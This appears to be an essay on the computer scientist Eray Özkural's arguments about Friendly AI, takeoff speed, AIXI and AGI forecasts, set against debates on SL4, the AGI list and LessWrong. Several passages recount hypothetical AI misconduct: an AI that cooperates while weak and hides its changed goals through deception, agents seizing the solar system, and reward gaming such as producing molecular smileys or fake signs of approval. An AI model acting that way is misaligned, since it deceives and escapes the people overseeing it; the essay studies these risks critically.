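# Eray Özkural's early debates on Friendly AI, takeoff and AGI design: SL4, the AGI list and related forums

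## Özkural, the mailing lists and what survives of the record

Eray Özkural is a Turkish computer scientist who works on general-purpose machine learning and has long argued, often on internet forums, that people exaggerate the dangers of advanced AI. The view he rejects took shape around 2000 among a fairly small circle of writers and programmers who met on mailing lists. They argued about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems across most domains. They also argued about how quickly it would pass human ability and what would make it safe. Two of the lists were SL4, which formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the AGI list, where the researcher Ben Goertzel was a leading participant.

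### Özkural's work

Özkural trained at Bilkent University in Ankara. The earliest entry on *Eray Özkural*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a 2004 conference paper, written with Cevdet Aykanat, on saving memory in FP-Growth, an algorithm that finds combinations of items recurring across large sets of records. His doctoral thesis, on parallel data mining, followed in 2013. He also published eight papers between 2011 and 2018 in the proceedings of the AGI conference, the field's annual meeting.

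That second line starts from the work of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of mathematical AI. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that would have produced the data so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural proposes that Solomonoff gave AI its axioms and so made it a rigorous science.

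Özkural has tried to build a version that runs. Such a system has to search for a program that solves a given problem, and one standard method, Levin search, divides running time among candidate programs in proportion to their prior probability. Finding a solution with probability P and running time t then takes a total time of roughly t/P, which is far too long when P is tiny. In *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (2011), he addresses this with a method he named Heuristic Algorithmic Memory. After each solved problem, the system revises the probability distribution that guides its search, so that it can draw on what worked before when it meets a related problem. Each revision in effect changes the reference machine, the programming language in which the system measures how simple a program is. He considers that harmless as long as the language can still express every program.

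*Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a smaller design for desktop computers. A probabilistic grammar for the programming language Scheme generates candidate programs, and the updates adjust the grammar's probabilities, reuse old solutions, and look for programming idioms and recurring subprograms. The search for recurring subprograms is much like Özkural's data mining, which also looks for recurring patterns. He had implemented much of the design, and the updates worked as he expected on toy problems. The result is modest compared with the forecasts he was making on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

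The company behind this work is Gök Us Sibernetik, which *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014), his main paper against the idea that AI threatens human survival, gives as his affiliation. The notes to a podcast episode, *#034 Eray Özkural* (2020), give the firm's English name as Celestial Intellect Cybernetics. On LessWrong he avoided saying how many people worked on the project, saying it might be an army of a thousand hamsters. He added that he did not think teams of more than five or six were good for this kind of work. He posts as "examachine". On Usenet in 2004 his display name was "Eray Ozkural exa", and he often leaves the dots off his surname online.

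### SL4 and the AGI list

SL4 had two ancestors, the Extropians list and Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list. The Extropians list was a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised its intelligence but reported three standing complaints: too little talk of what to do now, nobody present with the means to do anything, and too many poor posts. He meant the Singularitarian list to fix these problems. According to the announcement, its first priority was to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and not only enthusiasts with little money and a lot of spare time.

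Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. That July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit whose stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. The institute used SL4 partly for announcements. In April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft there on the structure of general intelligence, and a year later he told subscribers that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers".

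Posts on SL4 were typically long and dealt with the far future and how people misjudge it. In May 2006, for example, a subscriber named Bob Seidensticker asked whether subscribers should sound the alarm about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, replied that building an AI would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when AI would arrive. He then pasted in several pages of a forthcoming book chapter on the conjunction fallacy, people's habit of judging a detailed story more probable than a vague one although every added detail can only lower the odds. His main criticism of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was that it had far too many details to be true. By 2011, SL4's traffic had shrunk to almost nothing, and the discussion had moved to LessWrong.

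The AGI list was more of a workshop. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, lists in his curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021) a 1989 doctorate from Temple University, with a dissertation on global optimisation, and the chairmanship of both the Artificial General Intelligence Society and the OpenCog Foundation, which is named after his open-source AGI project. The list was running by 2004. Excerpts survive on the website of Marcus Hutter, the theorist who devised AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff induction with choosing actions that maximise reward. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one contributor objects that the "constant factors" in the theory hide the computation needed to try every other program before finding the best one. Another estimates that the exponent is small enough in practice to make human-level AGI feasible on silicon. A third tries to list every serious AGI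 project in the world.

Participants could be short-tempered. By July 2008, a thread about the binding problem, or how the brain combines separately processed features into one perception, had turned into a dispute about who was being honest. In *Response to Abram Demski message of Monday, July 14, 2008 10:59 AM* (2008), Ed Porter tells Mark Waser to give reasons for his criticisms if he cares about his reputation on the list.

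Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, and according to Timelines, OpenCog began the next year with a grant from the institute and code donated by the company Novamente. He stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. Given these ties, the two lists should not be treated as rival camps, with worriers on one and builders on the other.

### Three terms from the debate

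*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI designed so that its goals reliably benefit people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated this as a design problem. He asked which features and cognitive architecture would produce a benevolent mind, given that an AI's psychology may differ from a human's in ways that depend on its makers' decisions. Hibbard (2003) shared the goal but disagreed with this framing. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, he called it a fundamental error to leave out politics, and he quoted Yudkowsky's expectation that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

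In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which he first called Collective Volition, as the goal for such an AI. The designers would have the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew and understood more, and act on that, rather than give it a list of values.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, called "hard" if it is fast and "soft" if it is slow. The hard version relies on self-improvement, in which an AI that programs well enough rewrites itself and each improved version does the next rewrite. Much of the case for Friendly AI depends on takeoff being hard, because a hard takeoff would leave little time to correct a badly chosen goal, while a soft one would let people notice and repair mistakes. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff at length in blog posts in November and December 2008.

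### Where Özkural's own posts survive

Searches for Özkural's name in the public archives of SL4 and the AGI list return no messages by him. He may have posted under another handle, which a search by name would miss, but there is no evidence of an exchange between him and Yudkowsky or Goertzel on either list. His side of the argument survives on Usenet, the MAGIC list (a Google group for mathematical theories of AI) and LessWrong.

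In the earliest thread, *Strong AI research*, Ozkural (2004) wrote from a Bilkent address to the moderated newsgroup comp.ai on 12 July 2004. He asked for a survey of laboratories working on strong AI and for opinions on what a promising project would need. He posted twice more, on 25 July and 13 October, and the discussion drifted towards the philosopher John Searle, who had coined "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really thinks. Chris Malcolm of Edinburgh objected that Özkural, by asking for the requirements in terms of information, had assumed what Searle denied. Özkural took this well and asked which criteria would be better.

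The reply most relevant to the mailing lists came in September from Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple. Wang had a list of projects that each aimed at a complete thinking machine, had run for more than five years, and had produced both a prototype and publications. He referred Özkural to the AGI mailing list for discussion of these projects and gave the address of its archive. If Özkural read the reply, he knew of the mailing list by the autumn of 2004. He posted only once more in the thread, in reply to Malcolm, not Wang.

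The surviving threads on MAGIC are later and more technical. In January 2015 Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence*, circulated a draft on the physical limits of intelligence. He said it had grown out of discussions on the list, and he had begun it as an answer to "Platonist interpretations of AI" there. On 4 March 2016 Ozkural (2016) opened the next thread, *Proof that AIXI is more intelligent than plain induction*, by asking where he could find such a proof. Vaibhav Gavane replied within the hour that the list had discussed all this at length years before and that Özkural was "flogging a dead horse". Özkural agreed that they had talked about it but wanted a theorem to cite. Their exchange continued, courteously enough, for four more days. Gavane's remark means that Özkural was debating on MAGIC well before 2015.

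In the last MAGIC message, *Overlap between BPL papers and my previous HAM papers*, sent on 30 November 2016, Ozkural (2016) complained that a paper posted in October 2011 used a learning algorithm virtually identical to his own from March of that year, without citing him. He said that he was not accusing anyone of a particular charge and did not know what had happened. The thread contains no reply, so it gives only his side. Goertzel is among the recipients, which makes this the only surviving message from Özkural to Goertzel, but it does not concern takeoff or Friendly AI.

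Özkural copied both 2016 postings to ai-philosophy, a Yahoo group whose address he kept in his signature. In April 2016 another MAGIC member, Marcus Abundis, asked him how to find the group. Özkural's posts there are now hard to recover because Yahoo has since closed Yahoo Groups.

Nearly all of Özkural's surviving forum writing on AI risk is on LessWrong. Some of the comments can be roughly dated from their contents. In one, he says that SIAI does useful work when it draws attention to ethics. The institute dropped that name in January 2013, so he probably wrote the comment before then. In another, he responds to a book that he had heard was a bad influence on Elon Musk, and says he knew the author's previous papers. The book is almost certainly Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. A third comment contains a forecast for 2018, so it must be older than that.

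Özkural's 2004 thread is about how to recognise a serious AGI project and does not discuss friendliness. His earliest surviving objections to Friendly AI are on LessWrong, which opened nine years after the first email on SL4.

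## How to build AGI and how fast it would advance

Özkural and the theorists he argued with on the MAGIC list all started from Solomonoff induction, but they disagreed about whether a theory of intelligence needs goals as well as prediction.

### From prediction to action

If a computer program is written by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ of coming up. In his 2011 paper, Özkural gives the probability of a piece of data as the sum of these probabilities over every program whose output begins with that data.

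Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit (in reality infinitely many do). One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 12 bits long and prints 01 three times, then only ones. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one. The first program continues with 0 and the second with 1, so the prediction is 0 with probability 4/5 and 1 with probability 1/5. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits and the longer one gets all the weight.

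This method learns quickly, provided that some program could have produced the data. However long the data run, its expected total squared error is at most about 0.35 per bit of the shortest program that describes the true source. Finding the programs is difficult. Özkural notes that searching for a 400-bit solution would take about 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long as running it, which is impossible in the observed universe.

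AIXI adds actions and reward. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) describes it as acting to maximise a utility fixed in advance. In Hutter's theory, that utility is a stream of rewards. At each step, AIXI considers every possible environment program that reproduces its past observations and rewards, given its past actions. It weights these programs by length as before, calculates the expected reward of each course of action, and takes the first action of the best one.

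Suppose the two programs above now represent two possible environments, with the same probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. Pressing a left button gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. Pressing a right button gives nothing in the first and 10 in the second. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so AIXI presses right, even though it assigns the first environment four times the probability of the second. A pure predictor would output only the probabilities and doesn't need the rewards, but someone has to supply them before AIXI can choose an action.

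AIXI is also further from being computable than Solomonoff induction. Özkural points out that Solomonoff induction is computable in the limit, meaning that a program could get ever closer to the right answer if it ran forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI lacks this property, but also constructs a nearly optimal version that has it. Hutter's more practical version was AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length l that run within a time t. According to the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, AIXItl is provably as intelligent as any other program within the length limit, up to constant factors that may be enormous.

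### Yudkowsky's test for Goertzel

In 2003 Yudkowsky used AIXI to argue on the AGI list that Goertzel was not ready to build an AI smarter than people. They had disagreed about this before. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with the podcaster Shapira, Goertzel remembers Yudkowsky giving a talk at Webmind, Goertzel's first AI company, about why the staff should stop what they were doing.

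In 2003 Goertzel thought programmers would learn how to give an AI good morals by raising a young one. He thought they might also need a systematic theory, but he expected to find that out by experiment. Yudkowsky replied that without a theory Goertzel could not know whether he needed one, because some mistakes stay hidden until it is too late. He described a programmer who builds a purely selfish AI, teaches it that cooperation serves its interests, and assumes that its intelligence will grow slowly. As long as the AI depends on the programmer, it cooperates and the training seems to work. Once it is far more intelligent, cooperation no longer serves its interests, and by then it has learned enough about deception to hide the change.

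AIXI was useful to Yudkowsky because its definition is complete, so nobody could answer his criticisms by promising to add a feature later. The designer of an unfinished system such as Novamente, Goertzel's project at the time, could always give that answer. Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI could not, even in principle, solve some problems that people solve easily, and that anyone ready to build a safe AI should be able to spot such flaws.

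Goertzel said he did not see this and did not believe it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that the problem involved Gödel's theorem, with AIXI having to judge mathematical statements it could not prove. Yudkowsky said it did not, because AIXItl would learn whatever procedure the examiner used to mark the answers, and he expected it to do so better than people.

In the simplest version of his task, a player and an exact copy each decide once, separately, whether to cooperate or betray the other, and both do better if both cooperate. A selfish person who knows about the copy can reason that it will choose whatever she chooses, so she cooperates. AIXItl cannot reason this way because it considers only environments that fit within its limits on length and time. Running AIXItl itself takes far more computation than those limits allow, so it cannot represent the other player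 as a copy of itself.

This is a real gap in the theory, which treats an agent as something outside the world it acts on. Its implications for Novamente are less clear. Goertzel said that he had not thought hard about AIXI and was typing between other jobs. He argued that what he missed in a few spare moments was little evidence of what his team would notice in a system they understood far better. Yudkowsky answered that being too busy to think about a danger does not reduce it. That is true, but it does not show that a designer who misses a flaw in AIXI will miss one in his own system. No message shows Özkural taking part.

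### Özkural's question about plain induction

When Özkural raised AIXI on MAGIC in March 2016, he wanted to know whether its goals were needed. If AIXI is provably more intelligent than plain induction, anyone who wants the most capable AI has a reason to build an agent rather than a machine that only predicts. Without such a proof, the reward could be optional.

He had leaned towards the second view for years. In his 2011 paper, he wrote that an AI must have a universal computer, be able to learn any program, predict with probabilities and prefer simple explanations. Based on his own experiments, he added that it must reuse what it has learned. His system had solved six simple problems in 245 seconds with memory updates and 7,150 seconds without them. He deliberately left out autonomy and a robot body, and he doubted that AIXI combined with incremental learning would make a practical agent.

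Özkural told the list that he had proposed a measure of intelligence without a utility function. A utility function seemed to him an additional assumption, because intelligence could exist in nature without one. He wanted to compare his measure with the one behind AIXI and say exactly where his was weaker, if it was, but he said the two were not yet directly comparable.

In his first substantive answer, Vaibhav Gavane said the comparison was not yet well defined. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence applies to policies, which are abstract rules for turning a history of inputs into outputs, and some of these rules are uncomputable. He asked what kind of object Özkural's measure applied to. Özkural replied that it applied to physical systems, and that he might not accept a formalisation that included objects no machine could compute. That makes the comparison awkward because,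 as Gavane had pointed out, AIXI and Solomonoff induction are both uncomputable.

Gavane then pointed out that Hutter's original paper shows that AIXI also works as a sequence predictor, though with a looser bound on its errors. An agent can predict a sequence if each of its actions is a guess at the next bit and each correct guess earns a reward. Özkural said he remembered the result and promised to acknowledge Gavane in his own paper.

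The result does little to support either side. It shows that AIXI covers the predictor's task, which is a reason to call AIXI more general, but its guarantee on that task is weaker than the predictor's. A looser bound does not prove worse performance, so Özkural could not use the weaker guarantee to show that induction is superior. He did not get the theorem he had asked for, and his preference for a measure without goals still rested on a philosophical argument.

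### The forecasts

In November 2014 Elon Musk commented on the website Edge that AI might cause something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site, but someone had saved an image of it. A LessWrong user posted the text for discussion in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. Dataconomy's news item about the comment, *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern about Rapidly Advancing* (2014), is dated 19 November.

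Özkural rejected the danger but thought Musk was "not that off the mark" about the timing. He wrote, "We believe we can achieve trans-sapient performance by 2018." When someone asked what that meant, he said better than human performance on a sufficiently wide benchmark, and told the questioner to take such estimates with a grain of salt. He thought conceptually solid AGI projects, including OpenCog, had "a significant chance" by then. He said he had previously argued that neuromorphic approaches, which copy the workings of the brain, were likely to succeed by 2030 at the latest.

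The questioner complained that "sufficiently wide" meant nothing. Özkural answered that he could not disclose confidential research. When another user asked whether "we" meant Özkural's company, he said that the work was not dangerous in the slightest: "It is a tool, not even an agent." He added that he would write an agent next, to show what the code could do in robotics.

The 2018 forecast failed. In 2017 his Gigamachine was still working on toy problems, and Goertzel, whose project he had counted among the likely winners, now expects human-level AI in 2029. A commenter in the LessWrong thread later asked Özkural whether he stood by 2018, and the thread contains no answer. The dates Musk predicted have also passed. An early forecast from the other side of the debate failed too. Another commenter recalled a 2002 interview in which Yudkowsky said that a few years earlier he had expected the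 singularity between 2008 and 2015.

By 2026 AI had done things that would surely have scored well on Özkural's benchmark. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Özkural never said how broad the benchmark had to be, so it is unclear whether these results amount to trans-sapient performance. The systems responsible are large trained neural networks, which are very different from his search through Scheme programs. They are only loosely modelled on the brain, so they do not settle the neuromorphic forecast, which runs until 2030.

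His 2011 paper contains a more careful forecast, based on energy. He estimated that the brain performs about 5 trillion operations per second per watt, some 830 times the 6 billion or so that graphics chips managed at the time. At the 85 per cent yearly improvement that the chipmaker Nvidia projected, closing the gap would take about eleven years. Özkural allowed twelve, which gave 2023. A slower trend, with efficiency doubling every year and a half, gave 2026. After that, he argued, people could run simulated brains faster and more cheaply than real ones, even if every mathematical approach to AI failed. He acknowledged that this required sufficiently complete and efficient simulations, which efficient chips do not provide. AI did advance rapidly around his dates, but through trained neural networks rather than brain simulation.

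### Takeoff

Özkural expected the "infinity point", Solomonoff's name for the singularity, to follow. In a 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that human-level AIs would join the scientific community and speed up its work, including on AI. Özkural calls this paper the first on the subject, although the statistician I. J. Good had written about an intelligence explosion in 1965. Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff more narrowly with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement.

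In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant, while in hyperbolic growth it rises as the quantity grows. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows exponentially at 10 per cent a year doubles about every seven years. If the growth rate instead starts at 10 per cent and rises in proportion to the quantity, the quantity reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three-quarters. The formula gives infinity at year ten, which no physical process can reach. Özkural commented that in practice one could expect only a finite but significant improvement.

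He imagined this acceleration happening across a whole civilisation. Researchers and AIs would search for solutions in parallel and would waste effort if they could not share what they found. He therefore recommended free software licences and patent reform, and suggested shortening the term of protection if technology sped up. He wrote that no single company or organisation could or should have a monopoly on the knowledge needed for the hardest problems.

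Yudkowsky had a single AI in mind. In the 2003 exchange he told Goertzel that a badly designed AI might convert the solar system into computing material within a year. He added that he thought it would take much less time, and had said a year only because Goertzel disagreed with him about self-improvement. Goertzel is now closer to him on speed. He tells Shapira that Kurzweil was right about 2029 but too slow about what follows, since a human-level AGI could revise its own source code and build itself new hardware. He expects it to reach superintelligence within months. He is also generally optimistic about the outcome, so people can believe in a fast takeoff without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism.

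Özkural encountered the self-improvement argument directly on LessWrong, probably in 2015, when he returned to the Musk thread. He said that he could program an agent never to want to leave its box. A user called gjm asked how sure he could be of that after the AI had modified itself or designed its successor twenty times. gjm granted that developers could refuse to build such systems, but said that the temptation would be strong and that it would take only one team to give in. Özkural did not reply. He could have said that a tool has no wants and that improving it would not give it any. That answer would have covered his own system, but not the agents other people were trying to build, and gjm was concerned about those.

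By December 2020 Özkural was sceptical of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, according to the notes for *#034 Eray Özkural*. This need not contradict the 2011 paper, because one can expect science as a whole to speed up a great deal and still doubt that one program will rewrite itself to become far more capable than everyone else.

The question is still open in 2026. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold each year. Özkural's 2011 estimate used only hardware improvement, the slowest of the three, though he measured it per watt. With a tenfold yearly increase, progress would be steady if each equal step in ability needs ten times more computing power than the last.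 It would be exponential if ability grows in proportion to computing power, and AI that speeds up AI research could make it faster still. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off eventually as it reaches limits, but they write that nobody knows at what point, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

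## Whether AI needs to be friendly or autonomous

Özkural's fullest surviving statement on Friendly AI is a comment he left on LessWrong under his interview with Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user who in 2011 began emailing researchers a standard list of questions about AI risk. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists Özkural in the fourth set of answers, with nine other people. Kruel said he had no well-defined method of choosing interviewees. He wrote to anyone with a reputation in the field, followed up readers' suggestions, and published answers from people who asked to take part.

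The fourth set probably appeared in January 2012. A reader commenting on it mentioned that John Tromp, another of the ten, had lost to the Go program Zen a few days earlier, and that match took place that month. Özkural began his comment by thanking Kruel for the interview, so he probably wrote it at about the same time.

### His answers in the interview

Kruel asked by what years there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Özkural answered 2025, 2030 and 2045. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for the twenty people who answered in full, so his last two dates were earlier than most. He expected training to be the main expense, and guessed that teaching an AI basic science would take ten years and $10 million.

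He gave only a 10 per cent chance that such an AI would become a thousand times faster than a human within five years. He warned that an exponential gain in speed might bring only a linear gain in intelligence. In a search through programs, each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so a computer a thousand times faster finds solutions only about ten bits longer in the same time. The argument assumes that the complexity of the solutions an AI can find is the right measure of its intelligence, and he told readers to take it with a grain of salt. It is still a specific reason to doubt a hard takeoff, and he gave it almost nine years before the podcast that describes him as a sceptic.

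Özkural said that an AI would need to be benevolent only if it were an agent that had to deal with people socially, and he saw no reason to build such an agent. In his view, even a "God-level intelligence" could be an ordinary computer that solved scientific problems on demand. He quoted a 2006 paper in which Solomonoff hoped for a machine that would find cures for cancer and better superconductors, and said he did not mind if it could never pass as a rock star.

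His answer about human extinction was much more pessimistic. He declined to give a probability, but he thought autonomous agents with selfish goals would be very dangerous. An agent that wanted only to learn as much as possible would need ever more computers, and might take over the solar system and then spread to nearby stars. He argued that adding rules against harmful behaviour would not help, because the motive would remain. Even a selfless, life-loving AI might decide to scan humanity and archive it for later use. Its experience would eventually outweigh its original programming, so nobody could predict what personality it would develop. He warned, "play God, and you will fail," and advised against building fully autonomous agents at all.

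This makes his reputation for dismissing AI risk somewhat misleading. In early 2012 he thought the risk was small for the kind of AI he wanted to build and large for the kind that worried the Singularity Institute. His comments from two or three years later, in which he called the fears pseudo-scientific, don't mention the large risk he had seen in the second kind.

### The case against artificial persons

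In the comment, Özkural began with the uses people had suggested to him for fully autonomous AGI: robotic bartenders, geishas, cleaners and fire rescuers. He asked whether anyone really wanted a bartender who could work on general relativity while cleaning the glasses. A fire rescuer, he argued, had no need to consider whether to exterminate humanity once the fire was out. In his view, people who gave these examples had not thought about what the jobs required.

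From this he concluded that "artificial persons" (autonomous AIs with their own personalities) "simply aren't needed", and that making them friendly was therefore not a big concern. He accepted that programmers could formalise some ethical theories and build them into an autonomous AI, and he thought "benevolence" a more sensible aim than friendliness. But he did not want machines to develop distinct personalities or meddle in human affairs, and he preferred that humans "remain at the helm".

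He did credit the institute with drawing attention to ethics. He wrote that most engineers had little or no interest in the consequences of their work, and that none of the many good ones he had met at military firms had ever raised an ethical question. He urged AGI researchers to have no dealings with the military or the government, because such work could put everyone at risk. When people told him that military robots would need a sense of morality, he replied that war was murder and that a moral robot would not change that.

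Today's widely used AI agents partly support his premise about applications. As of 2026, companies routinely give ordinary jobs, such as answering customers, to models that can handle graduate-level physics. Adapting one general model is often cheaper than engineering a separate system for each job, so the overqualified bartender is no longer absurd. Many of these models also work through long programming tasks with little supervision. Generality and considerable autonomy have proved useful, but personhood has not been necessary, since most agents work on tasks that people set and don't need lasting aims of their own.

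### What the replies damage

One reply to Özkural was that the institute had never proposed an artificial person. It linked to Yudkowsky's essay "Nonsentient Optimizers", about a powerful system that pursues goals without being conscious. The possibility of such a system undermines the inference from "nobody needs artificial persons" to "friendliness is not a big concern". The knowledge-seeking agent in Özkural's own interview could take over the solar system without feelings. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendly AI also didn't mention persons, and covered any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

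Özkural's argument was stronger in the interview, because there he objected to all agents, whether or not they were persons. A program that only solves problems on request would fall outside Yudkowsky's definition if it never plans how to act in the world. Yudkowsky's 2001 text mentions an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material. That could happen only if the AI treated getting the answer as a goal and planned to acquire more hardware. A program that tries candidate solutions until its time runs out would not do this.

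Such a program might not be able to do the science Özkural wanted. Laurent Orseau, an AGI researcher in the same set of interviews, said the safest AI he could imagine was a question-answering system that was not allowed to ask its own questions. He doubted that it would become as intelligent as people would like, at least in a reasonable time, because it could not learn autonomously. This is a serious objection to Özkural's scientific tool, since much of science consists of choosing which experiment to do next.

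Özkural himself raised another objection, that someone will build an autonomous AI sooner or later, and answered that "there is no reason that person is going to listen to you". This is a reasonable reply to anyone who hopes to make AI safe by publishing guidelines, but it applies equally to his own advice not to build such systems. It also leaves the danger in place, because an autonomous AI that nobody needs can still harm everyone if one team builds it. By the time of the Musk thread, Özkural's robotics plans were moving him towards building agents. A robot controller can be far less capable than the agents he had warned about, but people may well reach those agents through a series of useful steps like this one.

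Another reply was that people are too slow to stay in the loop all the time, so many machines will be at least semi-autonomous. This is a good objection if being "at the helm" means approving every decision. The objection is much weaker if people set the limits and can step in, and Özkural had told Kruel that he could imagine useful semi-autonomous agents. A harder problem is that people could lose control without ever choosing to hand it over. The computer scientist Peter Gacs, another interviewee, said people were already giving up decisions to machines day by day, sometimes because it gave them a competitive advantage.

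The reply also raised the question of what counts as human, since the first mammals presumably wanted to stay in control too, and their descendants look very different. This gives people alive now no reason to hand control to machines, though it may be a fair prediction about evolution.

### His objection to CEV

Özkural mentioned CEV only briefly, as an example of "totalitarian sounding proposals". He did not want AI to replace people in critical decisions, and he thought that corrupt politicians, a broken economy and social injustice called for human solutions. The objection has some force, because under CEV one very powerful system would act for everybody on wishes they might never have expressed. A defender could answer that these would at least be humanity's wishes and not the programmers'. That helps with whose values the AI follows, but people who disagreed with its conclusions might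 still have no way to overrule it.

His alternative has a similar weakness. He wrote, "Give AI's to us scientists and engineers and that shall be enough." That would give a small group very powerful tools, and he had just said that most engineers were not interested in ethics. A scientific AI with no will of its own would still do what its owner asked, including military work. Refusing to work with the military, as he recommended, would help only if nearly everyone able to build such systems refused.

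### Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Goertzel on the lists

No message by Özkural about Friendly AI survives from SL4 or the AGI list, so his views can only be compared with those of the people who argued about it there. In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected any safety measure that depended on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it would eventually fail. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. Özkural agreed about restraint, and told Kruel that no security method would make a mind safe if it was smarter than all of humanity. He concluded that researchers should not build such a mind, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that they needed a theory of Friendliness before they built it.

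Bill Hibbard, who had accused the institute of leaving out politics, thought machines could learn good values. In 2001 he proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what they had learned into more intelligent machines, which would find human happiness rewarding. In a draft chapter that he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such machines would cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise people at least as well as people do and would not be fooled by a smiley face.

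Yudkowsky replied to both lists on 6 June 2006 with an old and possibly apocryphal story about a US Army neural network. Its makers had trained it to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake, because both rules fitted the training photographs equally well.

In the same exchange Yudkowsky gave a more exact example, in which an AI learns from three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The rule "human smiles are good" fits all fifteen examples, and so does "anything smile-shaped is good". The two rules differ only on something like a molecular smiley. At first the AI cannot make such things, so nobody has a chance to correct it. Once it can, the reward from countless smileys outweighs its makers' frowns. He added that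 this line of thought led to CEV, because the people who labelled the examples might have labelled them differently if they had known more or thought faster.

Hibbard answered on 15 June that he had given up fixed recognition. In his 2004 design, the AI keeps learning what people and happiness are, and it is rewarded for that learning when it agrees with humans. He also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was inconsistent, because it required an AI clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person.

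Yudkowsky's argument was stronger here. An AI can know exactly what people mean by "human" and still pursue whatever its reward measures. Rewarding agreement leaves the same problem, because the AI can then gain by producing signs of agreement, such as Yudkowsky's example of tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard made a stronger point when he said that nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so making friendliness more likely was about the best designers could do. Yudkowsky had no such proof. He no longer supported his 2001 design and could think of hardly any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct.

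In his interview, Özkural, like Hibbard, did not expect anyone to prove that an autonomous AI was safe. But he was closer to Yudkowsky on Hibbard's main proposal, because he blamed thinking in terms of rewards and punishments for producing goals centred on the AI itself.

Goertzel rejected the institute's view in an October 2010 blog essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The Scary Idea was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel thought its supporters had never made a rigorous case for this. They argued, for example, that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. He replied that developers build and teach minds rather than pick them at random, and he expected a useful theory of AGI ethics to come from studying early systems. He has kept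 to this view. In May 2024 he called provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept", and in October 2025 he published *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Both Goertzel and Özkural thought the institute exaggerated, but they disagreed about what to build. Goertzel wanted to raise autonomous AGIs with good values, while Özkural thought in 2012 that any values people gave such a system might not last. They were closer on method. In an undated LessWrong comment, Özkural said it would help if researchers did more experiments with AGI agents to show what could go wrong and how to deal with it. Such experiments would catch many faults, but they could miss an AI like the one Yudkowsky had described to Goertzel in 2003, which cooperates only while it is weak.

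## The later paper and blog critiques

In 2012 Özkural advised researchers not to build fully autonomous agents. Two years later, in *Godseed*, he tried to work out which goals would make such an agent do only good. He argues in the first half of the paper that a misprogrammed AI poses no threat to human survival. This is hard to reconcile with the second half, where he goes through eleven possible goals for a superhuman AI and several end with the AI killing or enslaving people. He posted the paper in February 2014 and must have revised it later, because the current text cites a 2015 article by Goertzel.

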